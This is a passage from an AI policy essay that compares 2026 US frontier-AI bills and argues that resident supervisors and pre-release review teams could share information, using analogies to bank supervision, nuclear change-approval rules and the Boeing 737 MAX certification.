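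Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. It would require a licence for each advanced model before release, and private organisations would do the testing. In September, Schiff had supported independent monitors inside the companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on private testers and contains no binding federal safety standards.

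Lawmakers have backed away from overriding state laws. A Senate draft in September would have overridden them (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and the original FRONTIER Act of July aimed for uniform national rules (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors call their rules "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

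Timing is the bigger obstacle. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would come almost immediately. Even if the new Congress passed the bill on its first day, most of it would not apply until July 2028. A developer that releases a new model every 120 days would have released four more by then.

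The White House is moving faster with a weaker measure. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### What each could do for the other

Supervisors could make a review shorter by answering some of its questions beforehand. In an earlier example, a team needed 120 days to answer 40 questions about a model. Suppose 30 of those concern arrangements that carry over from one model to the next, such as who can copy the weights and whether the monitors cover every agent. If supervisors keep those answers up to date all year, the same team could answer the other ten in 30 days.

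Unicorn's examiners could also tell the reviewers where to look. They would notice if an internal test that used to take six weeks took only two, while a visiting team would see only that the test had been completed.

The people who approve a model should probably not have supervised its developer. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors hesitated to give a failing grade partly because colleagues had recently given a good one. A resident team that had accepted a company's monitoring for two years would find it similarly hard to tell reviewers that the monitoring was poor. ARI's separate test team avoids some of this problem, provided the two teams share what they know, which NRC staff failed to do at Davis-Besse.

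A review would help supervisors in return by setting a date on which the developer has to prove its case. Without that deadline, a company can keep responding to a finding with revised plans while its models stay in use. An upcoming review gives the company a commercial reason to finish fixing the problem.

The approval would also give supervisors a written description of what the developer said the model could do and how it would be used. They could compare the model's later behaviour with that description, as nuclear inspectors do with a plant's accident analysis. A rule like 10 CFR 50.59, which sets out when changes to a US nuclear plant need prior approval, could determine when a changed model needs a new review. Under such a rule, the developer could connect an approved model to another tool without asking permission, provided the model's test results stayed within the approved limits.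 Supervisors could check the developer's records of these decisions.

Companies would have an incentive to describe large changes as small ones. Boeing obtained approval for the 737 MAX as an amendment to a 1967 certificate, even though the new aircraft had the MCAS flight-control program. An AI developer might likewise present a much more capable model as an update. Reviewers who saw only the application could find that hard to dispute, but supervisors who had followed the training would know how much computing power it used and what the early checkpoints could do.
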